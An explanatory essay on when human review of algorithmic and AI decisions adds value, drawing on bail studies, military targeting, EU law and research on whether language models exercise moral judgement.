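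People elsewhere in the system may have had access to the right information. *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe*, a news summary posted by LampLighter (2026), mentions an analyst's remarks that others missed and intelligence systems that were not connected to one another. If a reviewer checked Maven's recommendation only against the outdated record, the two would have matched, and the recommendation would have seemed confirmed.

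The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, so the software's role is unresolved. Officials say Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final call. Both statements may be true without contradicting Bloomberg's sources, because a commander could have had formal authority over the strike while an old database entry and a recommendation based on it largely determined the result.

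Civilian deaths can have causes other than speed and software. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew that had no AI. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody checks, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it copies the way the military already works. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene.

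The changes since the strike address information as well as speed. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven now checks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and helps analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. It also reports that the military uses more public sources. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so somebody has to act on the inconsistencies it finds.

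### Blame for overriding

A reviewer who believes that the system is wrong may still have good personal reasons to approve its recommendation. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 60% chance that a recommendation is wrong. If the officer overrides it by mistake, managers will assign the officer 3 units of blame. If the officer accepts it by mistake, the officer receives only 1 unit, because much of the blame falls on the system. The expected blame is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units for overriding and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units for accepting. An officer who wants to minimize blame will therefore accept the recommendation despite thinking it is probably wrong, and will override it only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 75%.

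A change to the law in Kentucky gives some evidence that blame affects judges. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research by the economist Alex Albright on judges deciding whether to require money bail. A judge who releases someone without money bail can look foolish if the defendant commits a crime, but if the judge sets bail that the defendant can't pay, nobody will find out whether jail was necessary.

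Kentucky's judges already received a prediction of each defendant's risk. It came from 12 questions, such as whether the defendant had missed court before, and the answers added up to between 0 and 24 points. Judges saw only whether the total put the defendant at low, moderate or high risk. In the months before June 2011, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges waived money bail in only 32% of those. The legislature then passed a law recommending that judges waive it for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation about high-risk defendants.

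The cut-off lay between 13 and 14 points. Defendants on either side of it were very similar, and the state had not changed how it calculated their risk. After the law took effect, judges waived money bail 50% more often for those just below the cut-off, but no more often for those just above it. The new recommendation had therefore changed the decisions even though the predictions had not improved.

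Albright attributes the change to judges being able to share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature. That is plausible, but judges may also have changed course because elected lawmakers had told them what the state wanted, and the study can't fully separate these motives. In either case, a recommendation affects a reviewer even when it contains no new information about the case, so an institution that sets the cut-off is already making part of the decision. Recommendations made judges more lenient in Kentucky, but McKay notes that new recommendations in another setting increased the detention of immigrants.

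### When overrides make decisions worse

Even a fully independent reviewer can make a system's decisions worse. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of the wrong ones but also overrides 30 that were right. After the review, 100 − 20 + 30 = 110 decisions are wrong, 10 more than without it.

This reviewer made 50 overrides and was right in 40% of them. When there are only two possible decisions and all mistakes are equally bad, review reduces mistakes only if more than half of the overrides are right. The reviewer corrected 20% of the wrong recommendations and overturned only 3.3% of the right ones, but there were nine times as many right recommendations as wrong ones, so the overrides added more mistakes than they removed.

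As the system improves, the reviewer can afford fewer errors. If only 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer still catches 20% of them, the review corrects ten mistakes. To reduce the total number of mistakes, the reviewer must then wrongly change no more than nine of the 950 right recommendations, or just under 1%. But some mistakes are worse than others. If a review makes 20 corrections that each save a family from eviction, and 30 wrong changes that each delay a payment by a day, it is well worth having even though it adds ten mistakes overall.

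*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines real overrides by bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. It covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended jail for about 16% of them. The judges clearly exercised their own judgment, overriding 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to jail.

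To measure the quality of those overrides, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they compared those releases with the 83% the algorithm scored as least risky. This kept a judge from looking less skilled just for being more lenient than the algorithm. Like the New York bail study, the researchers also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so they could look at judges who released nearly everyone with a low score and extrapolate to what would have happened if everyone with that score had been released.

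On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. These shares depend on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released. Without such estimates, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, but Angelova and colleagues got similar results from several estimation methods.

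The successful minority differed from the other judges in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and the defendants they chose looked similar on paper. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also seemed to overreact to individual cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk people in later cases, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

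A court might want to let only the best judges override, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. The best judges had similar politics and years of experience to their colleagues, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. It may be more practical to share what the best judges do, or to limit overrides to certain kinds of reasons.

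Experiments on other tasks show a similar pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people helped by AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. But when identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, AI alone 73% and the two together 90%.

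These two tests reflect the wider results. Combining people and AI tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed signs of a gain. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many used systems much weaker than today's. If the pattern still holds, better AI should have made it harder for a reviewer to improve on the system's decisions.

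In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from choosing which cases to automate rather than from showing people the prediction.

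### Why shared information matters

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why advice sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Its central idea is overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag a patient and they relied on separate evidence, the chance rises to 83%. But if both looked at the same X-ray and always flagged the same patients, the second flag would add nothing, and the chance would still be 6.5%. A doctor who thought the two opinions were independent would put it at 83% and might start a harmful treatment. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

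The full model concerns an unknown quantity, such as how severe a disease is. The person and the AI each average some of the available clues about it. The model measures each one's knowledge by its precision, which is higher when an estimate contains less random error. The person knows how reliable each estimate is but wrongly treats the two as independent, so the person counts shared clues twice. With p for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, h for the person, a for the AI and λ for the overlap, the average squared errors are:

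- Person alone: 1 / (p + h)
- AI alone: 1 / (p + a)
- Person with the AI's advice: 1 / T + 2λa / T², where T = p + h + a

The last term is the penalty for overlap. The table shows the case where p = 1, h = 1 and the person already has two thirds of the AI's clues.

| Precision of the AI | Error of person alone | Error of AI alone | Error of person with advice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
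| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | Person with advice |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | AI alone |

Weak advice makes the person's decisions slightly worse, because it contains little new information and the person double counts the clues they share with the AI. Better advice contains enough new information to outweigh that mistake. Once the AI is much better than the person, the double counting does more harm than the person's own clues do good.

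The fewer clues the person and the AI share, the longer the person stays useful as the AI improves. If the person has only a quarter of the AI's clues, advice always helps, and the AI alone becomes the best choice only when it is about 2.6 times as precise as the person. If the person has 85% of the AI's clues, combining the two is never best, and the institution should use whichever is more precise on its own.

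A reviewer who correctly allowed for the overlap would never make the result worse, but might improve it very little. In the last row of the table, such a reviewer would reduce the AI's error only from 0.417 to 0.415, which would rarely justify the cost of employing one.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the best option if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, which goes a little further than their model supports. In the model, an AI can learn only from the clues it can reach, which limits how precise it can become. If important clues are available only to someone in the room with the patient, the AI may never become precise enough to do better alone. The model also has not been tested against data on real decisions, and double counting is only one of the mistakes that reviewers make. People in the fact-checking experiment made nearly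 the opposite mistake by giving the AI too little weight.

The model is still useful for choosing a reviewer. An officer who rereads the payslips the program used has a high overlap with it and can be expected to add little, while one who telephones the carer has much less overlap. In Minab, a reviewer with a recent photograph of the school would probably have helped more than several who checked the military's records again.

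### What European law counts as a human decision

European law has had to decide whether a person's approval is enough, because some legal rights depend on it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

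Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations have a reason to add a human signature. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by issuing guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a company that did not make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender, which then refused someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had decided. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise applicants could be left without legal protection, because the agency would not have made a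 decision and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

The ruling is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction because it is based on what actually determined the result rather than on the lender's formal authority. It does not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for it to apply. It seems to cover a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but it is less clear whether it covers one that treats the score as one of ten facts.

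In the same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a different kind of approval. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the staff had enough influence on the outcome or the knowledge to assess the cases. It regarded their involvement as little more than symbolic. The drivers had lost their livelihoods without a proper chance to answer the accusation. The ruling required the company to prove that its review was real, which matters because drivers cannot see how Uber reviews their cases.

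Under the GDPR, the test is whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

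EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as hiring, credit and public benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they have postponed them to 2 August 2028. Even then, a system could comply with Article 14 and still leave its overseer with 420 cases a day and no time to read the files, which would make an override button of little use. Much will depend on how strictly regulators enforce the duties on the organisations that use the systems.

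### What makes review real

A reviewer needs a source of information that the system did not use, and time to consult it. For a sample of cases, the reviewer should also decide before seeing the recommendation, so that it cannot influence the answer. The number of disagreements in these cases gives the institution a baseline. If an officer working alone disagrees with the program in 15% of cases but overrides it in only 1% after seeing its answer, the officer is probably deferring to it. The 15% may include many mistakes by the officer, so someone still has to check who was right.

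Managers can test reviewers by slipping cases with known answers into their normal work. Suppose an office plants 50 wrong recommendations and 450 right ones over several months. A reviewer who overrides 10 of the wrong ones and 15 of the right ones does the same damage as the reviewer in the earlier example. Managers could not see this from an approval rate or a log of override reasons. The test takes time and may miss rare kinds of mistake, but it is much less work than reviewing everything twice.

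Reviewers also need protection when they override in good faith. In the example about blame, an officer who faced the same personal consequences for either mistake would override whenever a recommendation was more likely wrong than right. Managers can make the consequences more equal by asking for reasons when someone accepts a doubtful recommendation, as well as when someone rejects one. They also have to check the outcomes, which Lewis considers more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

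Not every case needs a reviewer. Angelova and colleagues suggest constraining the least skilled decision-makers if they can't learn from the best ones, and the fact-checking experiment supports sending people only the cases where the system is unsure. Amin and colleagues propose training AI to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap. An office that adopted these ideas might review 50 cases a day properly and let the system decide the other 370. It would then have to say openly that software makes those decisions, and many of the people affected would gain a right under Article 22 to have a person review the decision.

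## What is moral judgement, and do language models show it?

Moral judgement has three parts: noticing what matters morally in a case, weighing it when the rules don't cover the case or give the wrong result, and answering for the decision. Language models do fairly well on written tests of whether they notice what matters. They weigh it less like a person does, especially when law and fairness conflict, and different models weigh it differently. A model cannot bear the consequences of a wrong decision as an official can, so a person or an institution has to answer for it.

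Someone can have one part of moral judgement without the others. A trainee may notice that something is wrong with a decision but not know how much weight to give the problem. Economists use a narrower notion, payoff judgement, which covers only some of this weighing.

### When a just rule gives an unjust result

Aristotle explained in the *Nicomachean Ethics* why rules sometimes need correcting. A law has to be general, but lawmakers can't foresee every case, so even a good law occasionally gives a bad result. Aristotle thought a judge should then decide as the lawmaker would have done with knowledge of the case. English translations call this correction "equity". Aristotle compared it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

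Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives an example. A law sets a penalty for wounding someone with iron. Nobody can list every size and shape of iron object, so the law uses the general word. A man wearing a ring then hits somebody. He is guilty under the written law, but Aristotle thought he was not really guilty.

A judge in this case has to notice that the metal was only a ring, and that this matters because the lawmakers meant weapons. The judge must then weigh the purpose of the law against the reasons for applying it as written, such as treating people alike and letting them know in advance what the law forbids. A judge who acquits must explain the decision to the man with the bruise, and a higher court may reverse it.

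The £200 Covid bonus in Sayce's evidence is a modern case of the same kind. Counting a sales bonus as earnings is reasonable, but whoever wrote the rule was probably not thinking of a payment from the state to thank health workers in an emergency. An officer who notices this may still be unable to act on it, because many statutes leave no room for exceptions.

Equity also has drawbacks. If one officer in five makes an exception for the bonus, carers with identical payslips get different results, and the most persuasive carers may get the best ones. Aristotle's argument shows that some cases need an exception, but he gave no procedure for finding them. Several philosophers have taken the lack of a procedure as a reason to doubt that machines could find such cases.

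### Do machines lack something essential?

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and was alarmed at how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, a calculation that can be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgement that people acquire by living a human life. He concluded that a computer should not serve as a judge or psychiatrist, even if it could do the work, because its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns.

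Better performance by models can't refute this view, since Weizenbaum's objection never depended on poor performance. But where models decide better, following his view means that the people affected must accept worse decisions. A defendant jailed by mistake may see little benefit in having had a human judge if a model would have released them.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, similarly distinguished "reckoning" from "judgment" in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is calculation and pattern-matching, at which computers already excel. Judgment is careful thought by someone who is committed to understanding the world correctly and takes responsibility for acting in it. On this view, a program that reads a carer's payslip just processes a number, while an officer with judgment treats the payslip as evidence about a person and cares whether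 it is wrong.

Smith did not rule out machines having judgment one day, but he did not expect better reckoning alone to produce it. An AI agent that emails an employer about an odd payslip already shows some of the behaviour he had in mind. Smith could object that the agent has no stake in the reply. The disagreement is then about whether having a stake changes the decisions. It might do so mainly in unusual cases, where the decision-maker has to care enough to keep asking questions.

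Carissa Véliz argued in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that a moral agent must be sentient, meaning able to feel. She compared algorithms to the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave like people but experience nothing. She argued that something that has never felt pain or pleasure cannot really understand what it means to hurt someone, so it can neither act on moral reasons nor be accountable.

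One objection is that a doctor can judge how bad a kidney stone is without ever having had one. Véliz could reply that the doctor has felt other pains. A stronger objection is that a model may predict accurately how much a decision will hurt people without ever having felt hurt itself, and for some decisions that prediction may be enough. Her argument is therefore a better reason to avoid calling models moral agents than to avoid using them.

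Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in a 2015 article about autonomous weapons that no list of rules captures moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules can't have it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, make a similar argument from Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation requires. They argue that people have this ability and machines lack it, because engineers probably would have coded it by now if it could be coded.

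The argument works well against rule-based systems but is weaker against language models, because nobody wrote down the rules they follow. They learned from an enormous number of examples, and Aristotle also thought that people acquire practical wisdom through experience. Wood and Rebera add that developers can't train a targeting system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill, but armies can't train soldiers on every factor either. The important question is how well each copes with cases its training left out, and tests can investigate that.

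Purves and colleagues' other argument would apply even to a machine that always did the right thing. Their example is a racist who joins an army fighting a just war because he wants to kill people of a particular race. He obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets. Most people would still think it was wrong to send him, because he acts for the wrong reasons. A machine acts for no reasons at all, which Purves and colleagues find similarly troubling. The comparison is less persuasive for ordinary decisions than for killing, since few carers would object to a correct payment just because the program had no motive for making it.

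A common reply to all these arguments is that many officials only apply rules. A clerk who checks boxes is reckoning, in Smith's sense, and doesn't draw on any memory of pain. A clerk who follows the rules only to keep a job is not acting for the right reasons either. The Carer's Allowance officers had all lived human lives, but they worked for a decade from guidance that misstated the law.

This shows that employing people does not guarantee moral judgement, but it doesn't show that their capacity for it is useless. A clerk who usually applies rules can still stop and tell a manager that a result looks wrong, and a tribunal can ask the clerk why nobody raised the problem. If an office has trained its staff never to raise such doubts, it would lose little moral judgement by replacing them, but that is as much a reason to change the job as to automate it.

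Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders set a much lower standard in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside trigger, and can alter the rules that govern those changes. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm, even if it has no feelings or intentions. A program that learns which patients to refuse treatment would qualify.

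They also separate accountability from responsibility. Engineers can hold a program accountable by repairing, disconnecting or deleting it, even though blaming it would make no sense. This lets a hospital treat a harmful program as the source of a wrong without settling whether machines can be conscious. Deleting the program helps future patients, but those it has already refused still need an explanation and a remedy from somebody else.

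### Who answers when a system is wrong?

Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article. People normally hold the maker or user of a machine responsible because one of them could control it, or at least predict what it would do. A machine that keeps learning may do things that neither could have predicted. Matthias argued that it would be unfair to blame the maker or user for those things, and the machine can't be held responsible either.

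Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. The commanding officer sent it out but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death.

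The usual reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even when they could not foresee the outcome. Suppose a benefits office installs a model that learns from past decisions, and after a few months it starts refusing people who share an address with a previous claimant. Nobody intended or predicted this, but managers can be held responsible for choosing a system that could change, and for deciding how many of its decisions to check and how easy it would be to appeal.

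It also helps to separate blame from answerability. If the managers took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the office can still explain what went wrong, pay what it owes and correct the other cases. Product liability law already works somewhat like this in many countries, since a manufacturer that was not careless may still have to compensate people for a defective product. Maximilian Kiener, whom Wood and Rebera list among the philosophers responding to the gap, has defended a similar view in ethics, that people can owe an answer for harm that was not their fault.

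These replies seem right for most institutions, but they only show that someone *could* answer. The supplier may blame the agency's data while the agency blames the supplier's model, and the applicant is left waiting. To prevent this, a law or contract has to name in advance who must answer.

Someone who answers for a system must also be able to give reasons for its decisions. The law professor Eric Posner doubts that AI can supply them. In a lecture in April 2026, he said that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what produced its decision, though he acknowledged a similar gap between how judges justify their decisions and how they reach them (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). An appeal court reviews a judge's published reasons without knowing the judge's private motives, so a model's reasons could serve the same purpose if a named official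 checked them against the file, adopted them and was prepared to defend them.

### What tests of moral judgement measure

Researchers can test for noticing and weighing, but they can easily mistake a good answer for good judgement. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026), Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them because of the considerations that matter morally.

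A model might do well on a test of moral judgement without being competent because the test was in its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without any stable underlying competence. Haas and colleagues recommend writing new and unusual cases, including one about artificial insemination within a family, that a model can't answer by recalling a familiar debate.

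The roadmap also recommends changing one detail of a scenario at a time. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, gave examples to the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model should therefore change its answer when the party is added, but not when the day changes. A remaining difficulty for the roadmap is that moral views differ between cultures, so there may be no single set of right answers to score models against.

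The roadmap only proposes better tests. May thinks current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it. Some of the disagreement is about what "competence" means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if competence requires responsibility and concern for others, today's models don't have it, however they score on tests.

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral abilities of language models. Almost all of them looked at verdicts, such as whether a model calls an act right or wrong.

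| What the papers tested | Number of papers, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | 68 |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 33 |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Noticing which facts matter | 23 |
| Recognising that more information is needed | 3 |

A model's moral ratings may correlate highly with people's and still differ from them a good deal. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the average human ones, but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. Suppose people rate four acts at 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a model rates them at 1, 4, 7 and 10. The correlation is perfect, but the model is harsher about the worst act and more generous about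 the two best ones. Grizzard found a similar pattern. An office that used such a model to rank complaints would get the right order, but could get many decisions wrong if it used the model to decide which complaints deserve compensation.

### Ratings of advice

Some of the best-known results in this field are ratings of advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

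This measures people's opinions of the verdicts and reasons, which good writing can affect. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults compared GPT-4's and undergraduates' answers to moral questions. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's high ratings to its writing style.

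*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, to try to reduce the effect of style. It links trust in AI-generated advice to the quality of the advice and to whether people know its source. Giving advice in a column also differs from making a decision, because the letter-writer has already picked out what seems important and can ignore the advice.

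### Noticing what matters in a messy case

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find the important facts for themselves. They asked six models and a group of lay people to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would want to know. About 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs. The test therefore measured which features the respondents noticed and the reasons they gave, as well as their conclusions.

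The researchers began with 12 cases from earlier studies, and no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any part. They then wrote 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at noticing what mattered, and two did worse at weighing it. The models did not differ significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

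The gaps were modest. Based on the study's estimates, raters would have preferred the features listed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to those listed by a lay person about 53% of the time in the old cases and 41% in the new ones. The researchers had also picked the best human answer for each case, which made the comparison harder for the models. Professional philosophers did no better than the lay people.

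A more recent test gave a better result. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave eight newer models 1,000 short cases, first clean and then with distractions: an emotional but unrelated story, irrelevant details, or an old chat about something else. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same for all eight models. The test measures how consistently models notice features, and relies on earlier research for the assumption that they notice the right ones in clean cases.

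The two results may not conflict. The models in the later test were more capable, but the cases were probably also easier. An AI model wrote them, and the researchers kept those whose words signalled their moral theme most strongly, whereas in 2025 they had removed such words. So the 2026 test is good evidence that a distraction won't make a model miss a clearly marked moral issue, but weaker evidence that a model would notice an unmarked one. For example, a payslip that lists a £200 bonus contains no moral language, so a reader would have to ask what the bonus was for to notice a moral issue.

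Distractions can still change a model's verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites research by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional stories shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Kilov and colleagues used the same stories in their 2026 test. The shift may occur because distracted models notice the same things but weigh them differently, though confirming this would require testing both abilities in the same models.

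The format of a question can also affect a model's answer. Haas and colleagues describe models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. An institution can check for this with little effort by running each test case in several wordings. If the decision changes with the wording, a person should look at the case.

### Listing reasons and weighing them

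*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, scores the reasoning in an answer as well as the verdict. It has 1,000 scenarios, and people with training in philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for judging the answers, such as whether an answer considers everyone the decision affects. An AI judge checks a model's answers against these criteria, and leading models met only about 60–75% of them.

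Zhu and Lazar thought this unfair, because the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written essays, and a good essay leaves things out. When they asked three leading models to write checklists for 100 of the scenarios, the lists covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points. The philosophers missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models missed of theirs. 44% of the philosophers' checklists broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those checklists raised the models' essay scores by an average of 18 percentage points.

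Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the original scores were too low, but their figures also suggest that checklists are a poor test of judgement. Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, captured 86% of the philosophers' points, slightly more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84%. In essays on the same cases, Mistral 7B scored 54% and Gemini 72%. Even a weak model seems able to list what might matter, while a stronger one is better at turning the list into an answer. Zhu and Lazar accept that these are different abilities. An officer needs the second to reach a decision, because a list of relevant considerations doesn't show which ones count most.

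Weighing is harder to score because reasonable people disagree about it. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared models' and people's verdicts on which patient should receive a kidney. The models weighted patients' characteristics very differently than people did. They also rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to toss a coin. People expressed indecision more often, which may be the better response when two patients have equally strong claims. Extra training on a few examples often helped, so part of the problem may be that nobody had shown the models what was wanted.

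Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that language models also differ from one another in how they treat breaches of contract, so a lawyer who picks one is already making a legal judgement. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Lawyers have argued for over a century about whether a contract is a promise or merely a choice between performing and paying damages. A firm that changes its AI supplier could switch from one view to the other without noticing.

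### Following the law or doing justice

Courts provide the closest modern test of Aristotle's equity, because judges often have to apply a rule that seems unfair in the case before them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

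GPT-4o's verdicts, like those of law students, depended strongly on precedent and hardly at all on sympathy. Sympathy did influence the judges, and precedent mattered much less to them. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Posner and Saran had Claude write and then lightly edited, describes their attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it to consider sympathy. Its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

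Posner thinks this counts against AI judges, and he asked his lecture audience whether they would want law students as judges. If experienced judges are better than students, their willingness to depart from the rules may be part of the reason. But the experiment does not quite test equity. Aristotle's judge makes an exception because the rule doesn't serve its purpose in the case. A war criminal's likeable manner has little to do with the purpose of the law, and a less likeable defendant might well prefer to be judged by GPT-4o.

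Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the conflict between rules and justice more directly. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared three models with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, and examined reasons as well as verdicts. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. People balanced the two under either instruction. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do, but they stayed far more rigid than people.

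This is better evidence that the models are weak at weighing law against justice, because they could apply either standard when told to but still did not combine them. Whoever writes the instructions therefore makes much of the moral decision in advance. If a benefits office tells a model to apply the regulations, the model will probably make no exceptions, and if the office tells it to be fair, it may make decisions that a tribunal would overturn. Both studies used models now well behind the best, so newer ones may balance law and justice better.

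Some factors outside the law do affect models' judgements. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models for the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. The models showed a larger effect than earlier research had found in people. A model may therefore ignore sympathy for a defendant and still favour a victim, so an institution has to test for each separately.

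Models seem to be more consistent than judges. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, the sentences that models gave in two fictional cases varied significantly less than those of 123 retired judges. In another experiment that Posner described, judges and AI models decided which state's or country's law should apply to a dispute. The judges' answers were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, while the models applied the governing rules correctly every time.

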